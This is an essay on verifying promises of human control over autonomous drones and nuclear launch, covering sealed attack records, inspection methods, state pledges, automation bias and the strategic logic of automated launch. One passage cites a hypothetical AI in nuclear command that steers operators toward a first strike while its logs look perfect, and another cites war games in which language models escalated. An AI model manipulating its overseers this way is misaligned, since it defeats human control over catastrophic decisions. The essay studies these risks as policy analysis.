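However, the inspectors also have to recognise false records. If they recognise half of those they draw, their chance of catching the government falls to about 80%. If the forgeries are good and they recognise only one in ten, it falls to about 26%. Forgery is a serious worry now that AI can generate convincing video. A hash shows that a record hasn't changed since the military sealed it, but not that the camera was pointing at a real officer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes similar sealed records for AI agents in business, with the same narrow aim of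 letting auditors tell whether a record has been altered.

Sampling is also much better at exposing repeated falsification than a single false record. If only one record in the thousand is false, the inspectors have a 30% chance of drawing it, and they would have to draw 950 to raise that to 95%. To check the one attack that started a war, the neighbour would do better to demand the record of that specific attack.

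The treaty needs a strict rule for missing records. Even an honest military will lose some when the enemy bombs its control stations. But if the treaty lets a military exclude 50 lost records from checks, a dishonest one can include all 10 of its false records in the 50, and sampling the rest won't find them. The treaty could require a second copy of each record in another place and count a record as a failure if both copies are missing.

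Finally, sampling provides no evidence about weapons that the government never declared. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but if a state kept fifty unregistered drones in a warehouse, there would be no records of them to sample.

### Wreckage and reaction times

The neighbour can collect some evidence without the coastal government's permission. Kallenborn argues that arms control has concentrated on how states make and buy weapons, which works for nuclear weapons because they need rare materials and large factories. It works badly for autonomous weapons, since hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. He would put more effort into finding out how a weapon behaved in battle and punishing violations.

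One clue is speed. The neighbour's radars and cameras may show whether the coastal drones react to a new target faster than any officer could. Another clue is the number of drones, because two hundred that change course separately in response to events are unlikely to have two hundred attentive pilots. Altmann would treat both as reasons to demand the sealed records. But there can be innocent explanations. Kallenborn notes that drones can arrive together because somebody gave them a satellite-navigation route in advance. A military could also cheat by programming a two-second pause before each attack, though it would lose some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

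Wrecked drones can provide better evidence. Investigators may recover flight logs, images and video, and they can trace the parts. A drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly chose its own targets or followed a fixed plan. Kallenborn also considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. That seems too confident for small drones if Mittelsteadt is right that they can operate autonomously on ordinary processors.

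Militaries can make this work difficult by encrypting the data or fitting a self-destruct charge. Investigators also lack reference copies of most military software, although they often have them for commercial drone software. In the strait, many wrecks would be on the seabed.

The best-known case shows how far such evidence can fall short. A 2021 UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones had the technology. Three years later, Altmann could say only that autonomous weapons "may have been used" there.

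### How much anyone has tested

The methods are at very different stages.

| Method | Testing so far |
|---|---|
| Inspecting the firing subsystem | A design proposal; most weapons would need changes first |
| Looking for AI chips | A proposal, using ordinary hardware inspection |
| Hashing software | Routine in civilian computing |
| Scrambling software | Tested and, in 2021, easily broken |
| Monitoring emissions | A successful laboratory test on malware |
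| Sealing records of attacks | Familiar components, but the whole scheme was untested in 2024 |
| Examining wreckage | Common for tracing parts; less developed for proving autonomy |

The most encouraging result for the coastal drones comes from a laboratory test funded by DARPA, in which a monitor of electromagnetic emissions detected malware more than 99% of the time. Mittelsteadt describes the set-up as nearly identical to the one he proposes, except that the researchers were looking for an intruder's code and an arms inspector would be looking for code installed by the owner. An owner can practise evading the sensor and shield the circuits. If the sensor raised a false alarm in 1% of daily checks, two hundred compliant drones would produce two a day, and the neighbour would soon learn to ignore them.

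Altmann wrote in 2024 that sealed records still had to be developed and tested, first in simulations and later on real hardware, and that ways to cheat needed systematic study. No government appears to have published a trial of the full scheme since then. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, because militaries already record their remote attacks and the hashing software is widely used. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will. Nuclear inspectors are further ahead. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has spent more than a decade developing procedures for inspecting nuclear sites and has tried them in mock exercises.

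### A hidden second version

A government could pass every inspection and secretly keep an autonomous version of the software. Gubrud and Altmann accept that inspectors can't rule this out. They rely partly on the argument that a useful autonomous weapon should need extensive development and testing, and that large programmes are hard to hide.

A reported test in Ukraine suggests that smaller attacks are easier to hide. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a test from two years earlier, citing a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without any human decision. Kyiv has not confirmed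 the test and officially fields no such weapons. If the account is true, the test stayed out of public view for about two years, even in a closely watched war. However, Russian intelligence may have known sooner, and ten drones are far fewer than two hundred.

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme provides a second safeguard, because a government that used a hidden version of the software could not produce a genuine record of the attack. This could deter a government that expects to be held to account after a long war or a border clash. It would do much less to deter one that expected to destroy its neighbour's fleet in a night. A check that comes months after the attack is far too late by the timing test for built-in limits.

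### A person who only presses "approve"

A sealed record may accurately show that an officer ordered an attack without showing that the machine made the decision. Militaries increasingly use software for most of the targeting work before a person sees the target. According to Drone Wars' *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, the British army's Asgard network uses AI to identify targets, rank them and suggest which weapon to use. A process that once took hours or days now takes seconds or minutes.

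Gubrud and Altmann anticipated this and set a strict standard. The commander must have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh the likely harm, without relying on the machine's assessment or on data it has already processed. If the information isn't good enough, the commander must hold fire. The operator might also have to take separate actions to select the target and to attack it. Few militaries would accept all of these requirements today, because they rule out much of what militaries are buying AI to do.

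The law of war provides another way to judge a click. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the particular person or object to attack. A video of a finger on a button doesn't show that anyone did any of these. If the record includes everything on the officer's screen, inspectors can at least see what information the officer had about the boat and for how long.

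They could also look for patterns over many attacks. An officer who approves 40 targets in two minutes spends an average of three seconds on each, and one who has never rejected any of the machine's suggestions may not be judging them at all. But if the targets are landing craft full of soldiers, quickly approving all of them may be the right decision. Exercises would give clearer evidence, because the organisers could secretly include some fishing boats among the suggested targets and count how many the officers approved.

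The information on the officer's screen may also be misleading. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI in a nuclear command system that displays correct authentications and an ally's confirmation, but gives the confirmation little weight and steers its operators towards a first strike. The logs would look perfect, so to catch something similar in the coastal drones, inspectors would need the raw sensor data as well as the summary the officer sees. The military would be more reluctant to hand over the raw data.

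### Who fired, but not why

Even a perfect record of human control doesn't show that an attack was defensive, because an officer can examine a target carefully and still order an attack that starts a war. Sealed records are therefore much better evidence for the promise that a human will decide than for the promise that the drones will only defend.

Sealed records could still help with some disputes about defence. Gubrud suggests that the seals might tie an attack to a place as well as a time. If both sides sealed their records, they could establish that a coastal drone hit a ship at 05:40, 15 km from the coastal state's shore, and that the ship had fired at 05:32. That would strongly support the coastal government's claim of self-defence. If the ship had not fired, the two sides would still disagree about whether it was about to, and the drone's records could not settle that.

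The records might be most useful after an accident, such as a patrol drone mistaking warning shots for an attack. A console record with no order in it would support the government's claim that the machine malfunctioned. But a government could also deliberately use the drone's automatic mode to sink a patrol boat, then produce the same kind of record to deny responsibility. To discourage this, the treaty would have to hold a government as responsible for an attack without an order as for one that an officer ordered.

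## What the promise of human control over nuclear weapons covers

A record of who ordered an attack is little use after a nuclear launch, so other states have to judge a pledge of human control largely by its wording. The US, Britain, France and China have all promised to keep people in control, but their promises cover different things. One wording covers only the final decision, while another also includes the people who interpret the radar data.

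### What governments have promised

| Date | Who | What people are to control | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US, Britain, France | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Policy statement, not binding |
| November 2024 | US and China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders' statement, not binding |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI | Recommendation to states |
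| November 2026 | US and China, in an American minister's account | "Major military actions" that involve AI | Oral account of an understanding |

The 2022 statement comes from a working paper that the three governments submitted to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that the paper never mentions AI. Its promise would apply equally to simpler automatic devices, such as a timer. Britain's defence AI strategy of the same year promised human political control of nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in the country's strategic systems. That wording leaves room for AI in those systems.

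The US government then tried to get other countries to adopt the 2022 language. According to Shanahan, the State Department put it into the first draft of a declaration on the military use of AI, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress included a related statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Congress can change this policy without other countries' consent.

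President Biden and President Xi made the 2024 statement in Lima. It matters mainly because China joined it. It is also the narrowest of the four texts, since it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and none of the work before or after that decision.

The two countries' position in late 2026 is broader but less exact. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Describing the result on television the next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the reported remarks, although firing one would surely be a major military action. He also spoke of humans being "involved" in decisions that AI makes, which is weaker than humans making them. Neither government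 has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The American military intends to use AI in nuclear command. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

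The other five nuclear-armed states have said much less. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly listed statements on this subject from only the US, China, France and Britain, and urged other governments to make similar ones.

- **Russia** reserves the decision for its president in the nuclear doctrine it revised in November 2024. That identifies who decides but makes no promise about AI.
- **India** gives the decision to a political council. Su and colleagues found that its official documents largely avoid the subject of AI and nuclear weapons, although retired officers discuss it.
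- **Pakistan** gives the decision to its National Command Authority, a body of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister.
- **Israel** does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly publish a policy on how it would decide to use them.
- **North Korea** passed a law in 2022 that gives Kim Jong Un sole command. The same law says that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike shall follow "automatically and immediately". This may mean that officers would act on a standing order, but an adversary can't rule out a machine.

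### The UN vote

Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report to international forums on how they carry out those policies. Despite the word "demands", General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

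The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The vote in committee a few weeks earlier was 115 to 8, again with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* lists the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the US. China was not among them, but all the nuclear-weapon states either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school.

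The US, France and Britain voted against a text that quotes their own promises, but that doesn't prove they have abandoned them. The resolution calls on governments to publish how they keep control, which none of the earlier statements did, and a government may support a principle without wanting the UN to supervise it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general as a step towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control of the technology. Klare sees the vote on the nuclear resolution as consistent with that outlook.

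On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to a complete ban on nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT normally attend that treaty's review conference, but the 2026 conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

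### Control of the decision is not a ban on AI

None of these governments has promised to keep AI out of nuclear command entirely. American doctrine, as Shanahan summarises it, divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. The 2024 wording covers only decision-making.

The table compares how far each wording would restrict AI. The entries are interpretations, because the governments have published no list of their own.

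| Use of AI | Control of "the decision to use" | Control of "informing and executing" | UN resolution | No AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Allowed | Allowed if people check it | Allowed with human oversight | Forbidden |
| Advice and options for the leader | Allowed | Allowed if people take part | Allowed with human oversight | Forbidden |
| Choosing targets | Probably allowed | AI may suggest, people must settle | Allowed with human oversight | Forbidden |
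| Launch | AI may not decide, but might carry out a person's order | People must also take part in carrying it out | AI may not start a launch by itself | Forbidden |

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports 40 incoming missiles. Under the 2024 wording, the system could send that report straight to the president's phone, because the president would still decide what to do. The 2022 wording would probably require officers to check the report first, because telling a president that the country is under attack is clearly critical to informing that decision.

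AI can support decisions by summarising intelligence, estimating casualties or predicting how an enemy will respond. The 2024 statement does not restrict these uses. The 2022 statement requires human "involvement", but that could mean a team rebuilds the AI's estimate from raw data or one officer reads it and passes it on.

A leader may approve a nuclear strike on an enemy's missile forces and leave software to match warheads to silos and mobile launchers. It is unclear whether the 2024 promise covers software that determines where many of the warheads land once a person has decided to use them. An AI system that changes the targets after the leader approves the strike would be harder to reconcile with either wording, particularly if one of the new targets is close to a city.

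**Launch.** All four wordings forbid an AI system from deciding on its own to fire, but they differ on what may happen after a person decides. A state could remove the crews from its silos, let software verify the president's order and fire the missiles, and truthfully say that a human had made the decision. But it would break its promise under the 2022 wording, which requires people to take part in "executing" the decision.

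A complete ban on AI in nuclear command would avoid some of these arguments but start others. Early-warning computers have sorted signals automatically for decades, so the parties would have to agree where ordinary automation ends and AI begins. They would also have to define nuclear command. Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on military AI, worries most about systems outside it. For example, an image-recognition program that tracks ordinary army vehicles may shape an intelligence report that later reaches nuclear planners, who may not know that AI contributed to it.

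Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. He thought indirect use in neighbouring systems was "all but certain". A narrow pledge would allow such use, and even a ban on AI in nuclear command might not cover it.

### A leader with a few minutes

AI in a warning system can lengthen or shorten the time a leader has to decide. In a hypothetical example with invented times, a missile fired from a submarine will land in 15 minutes. Sensors need two minutes to detect it, officers need five to assess the data, and the order to retaliate needs five to reach the crews. That leaves the president three minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to one minute, the president has seven.

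Su and colleagues acknowledge this possible benefit. However, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, warned at a forum in November 2026 that fast AI could leave people less time to deliberate. Both can be right, because a government that previously planned to wait for the first explosion before retaliating might decide it can now trust its warning system and launch earlier. Its leader would then have seven minutes instead of several hours. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. Su and colleagues have so far found no direct link between AI and such postures, but several states have explored using AI in early warning.

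A warning has to be accurate as well as fast. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, and the system detects 99% of attacks but gives one false alarm every ten years. Over 1,000 years it would produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms would be real. In a severe crisis, when an attack might be a hundred times more likely, an alarm would have about a 50% chance of being real, provided false alarms were no more frequent. A president told only that the system "detects 99% of attacks" could badly misjudge how likely either alarm was to be real.

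Nobody knows the true figures. Su and colleagues report a common concern that the few nuclear crises in history provide too little data to train or test such a system. Engineers can simulate attacks but can't be sure a real one would look like the simulation.

Under the 2024 wording, a government keeps its promise whether the president decides in seven minutes or in one. No pledge sets a minimum time for the decision. A government could strengthen its promise by adding that it will never plan to launch on a warning alone, but that would be a promise about its nuclear posture and a much greater concession.

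### Three options on a screen

A leader can also have plenty of time but few options. An AI system might consider 200 possible responses to an attack and show the president three, all nuclear. The president could think for an hour and pick the smallest. A human would have made the decision, but only after the software had ruled out every non-nuclear response.

This would be consistent with the 2024 pledge. Whether it breaks the 2022 pledge depends on how much the officers do. People are clearly involved in informing the decision if the officers can see the 197 rejected responses, add their own and explain to the president why the software ranked the options as it did. If the officers only proofread, the promise has become a formality.

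Staff officers have always narrowed leaders' choices, so AI didn't create this problem. But a president can ask a general why there is no option to wait, and can draw on years of acquaintance to judge the general. Software may have a consistent bias that nobody has noticed. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, contributed to escalation or nuclear use.

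Shanahan recommends that American security leaders require disclosure whenever somebody uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would be a useful addition to the pledge, and a state could do it without revealing secrets. But disclosure alone would not restore options missing from the list. A simple rule that the list must always include waiting and a non-nuclear response would help more with that problem.

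### Orders written in advance

Some leaders have given instructions on nuclear use in advance, in case an attack kills them or cuts them off. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack destroys the government.

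Both arrangements satisfy the promise of human control as written, because it doesn't specify which human must have control. A submarine captain who opens the letter can still consider whether the government has really been destroyed. An adversary would be wrong to read the pledge as a promise that the president will decide.

A standing order to a machine is a harder case. A leader might sign an order for a machine to launch if sensors confirm nuclear explosions in the capital and all contact with the government is lost. The leader could claim to have made the decision in person when signing it. The Soviet Perimeter system, which could pass on launch orders after an attack on the leadership, is the best-known design of this general kind, although it kept some people in the chain.

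That claim is unconvincing because the leader decided only how to respond to an imagined attack, and the machine would decide whether the actual event matched it. If a meteorite struck the capital and cut communications, the machine could mistake it for an attack, and nobody would be in a position to notice the error. The UN resolution deals with this case best, since the machine would be starting the launch by itself, though a lawyer could still argue that the leader's signature had started it. A clearer promise would say that a person must decide whether to launch after learning of the particular attack, with a real chance to refuse.

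### Automation bias

All these pledges rely on people to use their power to overrule a machine when it is wrong. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and Shanahan expects this bias to be worse under the time pressure, uncertainty and stress of a nuclear crisis.

Psychologists have measured automation bias in the laboratory. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and responded to events. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them to events and recommended actions, and others had only the gauges. The experimenters told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

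On a few occasions the aid gave no alert when it should have. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. On other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted. The students followed the wrong advice about 65% of the time, although the correct information was in front of them.

In a warning centre, the first kind of mistake would be to miss an attack that the computer had also missed, and the second would be to confirm a false alarm. If officers confirmed 65% of the false alarms in the earlier example, one would reach the president about every 15 years instead of every 10, a much smaller improvement than the phrase "human control" suggests.

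Those figures don't apply directly to nuclear command. The students were novices with nothing at stake, while warning officers train for years and know that false alarms happen. But the students could check a gauge that was always right, and a warning officer may not have one.

People often cite the Soviet false alarm of 1983 as proof that a person can be a good safeguard. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction when his computer indicated five American missiles. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more, and he distrusted the system because it was new. But an officer whose modern system had worked perfectly for ten years would have less reason to distrust it, and the better the system performed, the less practice the officer would have in overruling it.

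A government could test whether its officers catch false alarms by slipping some into its drills and counting how many the officers reject, as with the fishing boats hidden in a drone exercise. A promise of human control over nuclear use would mean much more if the state making it knew that its officers caught nine false alarms in ten.

### What each state means by control

Two governments may honestly make the same pledge but mean different things by it. Su and colleagues found broad agreement that people must retain control of nuclear decisions, but one country may take that to mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop. Governments also haven't fully specified which actions count as "critical to informing and executing" a decision.

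The difficulty arises partly because the debate borrows its ideas from the talks on autonomous weapons, which emphasise accountability, human judgement and the ability to intervene. States interpret all of these differently, and whether a system counts as under human control can depend on which one they choose. Suppose a system will launch missiles in five minutes unless a general cancels. The general is accountable for the result and can intervene by cancelling. But if the general has fainted, the missiles launch without anyone having judged that they should. A state that defines control by accountability or intervention could call this human control, while one that defines it by judgement could call it an automated launch system.

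Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and work out what human oversight requires for each nuclear function. States could do this without revealing how their systems work. The US and China might agree, for instance, that an officer's silence must never count as consent to launch. That rule would settle the case of the general even if the two sides defined "control" differently.

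### Is the pledge worth anything?

Sceptics can argue that a human-control pledge only describes what leaders would do anyway, since hardly any leader wants to give away the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge also fails the test for a costly signal, because a government secretly building an automated launch system could sign it too. The states that signed have mostly kept the freedom to use AI everywhere except in the final decision, and they would not support a UN resolution that asked them to explain how they keep control.

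Defenders of the pledge can argue that it is useful even if it proves nothing about a state's command system. Shanahan calls the 2024 agreement important, but only a first step. A stated rule can give later negotiators agreed wording to start from, and a government that departs from it is expected to explain why. Officials can also cite the rule within their own government when someone proposes removing an officer to save ten seconds.

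The pledge may also be easier to believe than a promise about defensive drones, because the two sides' interests partly coincide. A state may gain a great deal by falsely promising never to attack, but if its computers might start a nuclear war by mistake, it endangers itself as well as its rival. The pledge is no easier to believe from a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike and thinks automation would protect it. Shanahan notes that a state's belief that its rival is handing nuclear decisions to AI could by itself be destabilising, so even a little reassurance has some value.

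The record since 2022 partly supports both sides. The UN resolution quotes the earlier pledges and calls for more, much as defenders of the norm would expect, and RSIS thinks it has created a platform for further talks. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step that great-power rivalry and uneven commitments will limit. In September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the wording of the pledges has not become more exact. The State Department dropped the nuclear sentence from its declaration, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen was vaguer than the Lima text of two years earlier.

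Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A joint written sentence that mentioned nuclear weapons would require very little of them, but it would show that the promise had outlasted the American president who first made it.

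## Why a state might gain from automating nuclear launch

Few leaders want a computer to decide whether their country fights a nuclear war, but a leader who wants to frighten an opponent may gain by giving up that decision, or by seeming to. Suppose a nuclear-armed state seizes part of a neighbouring country and threatens a nuclear attack on anyone who helps the victim. If the victim's allies also have nuclear weapons, they may think the threat is a bluff, because the state would risk its own destruction by carrying it out. They would have less reason to think so if a machine were set to launch automatically, because the prospect of retaliation wouldn't stop the machine from launching.

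### A driver without a steering wheel

Game theorists call this kind of contest a game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs in the table are invented, and each cell lists driver A's first.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **A drives on** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If A expects B to drive on, A does better to swerve and lose 10 than to crash and lose 100. B knows this, so B has little reason to believe A's threat to drive on regardless. But if A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, A can no longer swerve. B now has to choose between losing 10 and losing 100, so B swerves and A wins.

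Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that an automated launch system could work like the missing steering wheel in a game of chicken. Leaders can commit themselves in other ways, such as making threats in public, keeping missiles on high alert or letting junior officers order a launch, but somebody still has to choose to fire. A machine could remove that last choice, although a person would have to build it and switch it on.

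In a game of chicken, a driver can try to force the other to swerve by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. This works only if the other driver sees it, and it is disastrous if the other driver has just done the same. Similarly, automating nuclear launch can put pressure on a rival only if the rival knows about it, and two states with automated systems could find themselves in a crisis from which neither can back down.

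A doesn't have to convince B completely. If B drives on instead of swerving, it gains 10 if A swerves and loses an extra 90 if A doesn't, so B should drive on only if the chance that A will drive on too is below 10%. If B would lose 1,000 in a crash instead of 100, it should swerve when that chance is above 1%. The economist Thomas Schelling built his theory of nuclear brinkmanship on this kind of risk. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge.

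An off switch weakens the threat, because the opponent may expect the leader to use it at the last moment and so doubt again that the state would launch. Without an off switch, nobody can stop a launch that the machine orders by mistake.

### Three surveys about Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument in three survey experiments in Britain, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Their scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

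In one version of the story, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning system detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, and the second adds that the automated system is on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should join other NATO forces in crossing it, which measured their willingness to back down.

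Schwartz and Horowitz first surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, each of whom read one version. In the version about the automated threat, a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. A real system might well include an override, so they removed that detail from the second survey, which about 1,060 members of the public took in February 2024. They used the softer wording again in October 2024, when they surveyed 117 Members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

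| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12 points | Up | No clear change, about 39% either way |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Down | Down, but possibly by chance | Down 9 points |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Up | No clear change |

In the first survey, the share of respondents strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20% when the threat was automated. Even so, 42% to 47% supported crossing it, perhaps because Britain has promised to defend Estonia or because they thought Russia was bluffing.

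The second group of citizens found the threat more believable but didn't clearly back down, while the MPs backed down without finding it more believable. Neither result fits neatly with the theory that people back down because they find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. This explanation requires MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, because only the best estimate matters in the simple game of chicken. Alternatively, MPs may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The survey didn't test either explanation.

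The result for MPs is also statistically weak. The nine-point gap is a net change of ten or eleven people. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. But the MPs answered three questions of this kind, so the chance of at least one such false result was nearer 6%.

Schwartz and Horowitz had expected an automated threat to also work against Russia, by making Britons more fearful and more supportive of military spending. They found no clear difference from an ordinary nuclear threat, possibly because both frightened people about as much as any threat could. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the automated threat did increase the public's fear of Russia and support for military spending when compared with a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. A leader who has already decided to make a nuclear threat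 might therefore see little added disadvantage in automating it.

Members of the public were randomly assigned a version to read, so the surveys are good evidence that automation itself changed their answers. They are much weaker evidence of what a British government would do. No respondent's decision put London at risk or had to be agreed with the rest of NATO, and the average MP is not an expert on nuclear weapons. The surveys covered only one target and one threatening state. The MPs answered two years ago, and advances in AI since then may have made an automated launch system easier to imagine.

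The surveys also left out the hardest part of making such a threat, convincing an opponent that the machine is real, because respondents learned this from their own intelligence agencies. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a state would be tempted to bluff, because a false claim could bring the same advantage with no risk of an accident. Showing an opponent the software would be more convincing, but few states would do it because it might reveal a weakness. They think the claim would be most believable from a government that was losing a war, or from a dictator known to distrust his own officers. They call the effects they found "meaningful but modest".

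### The Soviet system called Perimeter

No state is known to have made a nuclear threat of this kind. The closest real system, the Soviet Union's Perimeter, had a different purpose. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, and Perimeter was meant to get the order through anyway. The following rough description of how it worked draws on several accounts.

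1. In a crisis, the leadership sends a preliminary command, which allows a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions.
2. Sensors register signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation, air pressure and ground shocks.
3. The system checks whether it still has contact with the leadership and the military's General Staff.
4. If contact is lost, the power to launch passes to officers in a protected bunker.
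5. A radio signal launches special rockets, which fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and transmit the order to fire. The missiles below can launch without any action by their own crews.

Accounts differ on how much the officers in the bunker had to decide. In a December 1992 interview that the National Security Archive later published, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said there was "no need for anyone to push a button". He added that the system was off except in a crisis.

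Nine months later, the same American interviewer spoke to Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger. According to the interview summary in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice and that nobody ever built it.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. It describes a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automatic. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) says that outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers had, but that Soviet documents show the system never operated in a fully automatic mode. Those documents and Surikov's account make it likely that a person stayed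 in the chain, but that person was a weak safeguard if their job was only to carry out mechanical procedures.

The Soviet government kept all this secret. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, the first was relaying a launch order from Perimeter, and the second was a long-range missile that launched when it received the order. Slate says Blair's article was the first public account of the system's details. It appeared nearly nine years after the test and almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

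Eisenhower addressed the same danger by giving his commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons instead of automating their launch. Blair reports that similar American arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s.

Perimeter may still be in use. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites an interview in which a former commander of Russia's missile forces said the system had been improved and was working.

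### Why silence proves little

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but doesn't tell anyone in time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a character's complaint about this secrecy. The complaint is right about a machine meant to coerce, because the other side has to know about the threat before it acts. If Putin wants to use an automated threat to keep NATO out of Estonia, NATO has to know about the threat before it sends aircraft.

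A machine meant to guarantee retaliation can be useful even if the enemy doesn't know it exists, because it would still send the launch order after the leaders were dead. It could also make leaders less hasty, since they could wait to see whether a warning was real without fearing that they would lose the chance to respond. Keeping the machine secret also helps protect it, because an enemy that knows about its bunker and antennas can attack them first. But a secret machine can't deter an enemy from trying to kill the leadership.

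Soviet officials considered a way to get both benefits. According to Podvig, one idea from the 1980s was to switch the system to automatic when tension was high and tell the adversary that it had been done. The idea didn't win enough support among the leadership.

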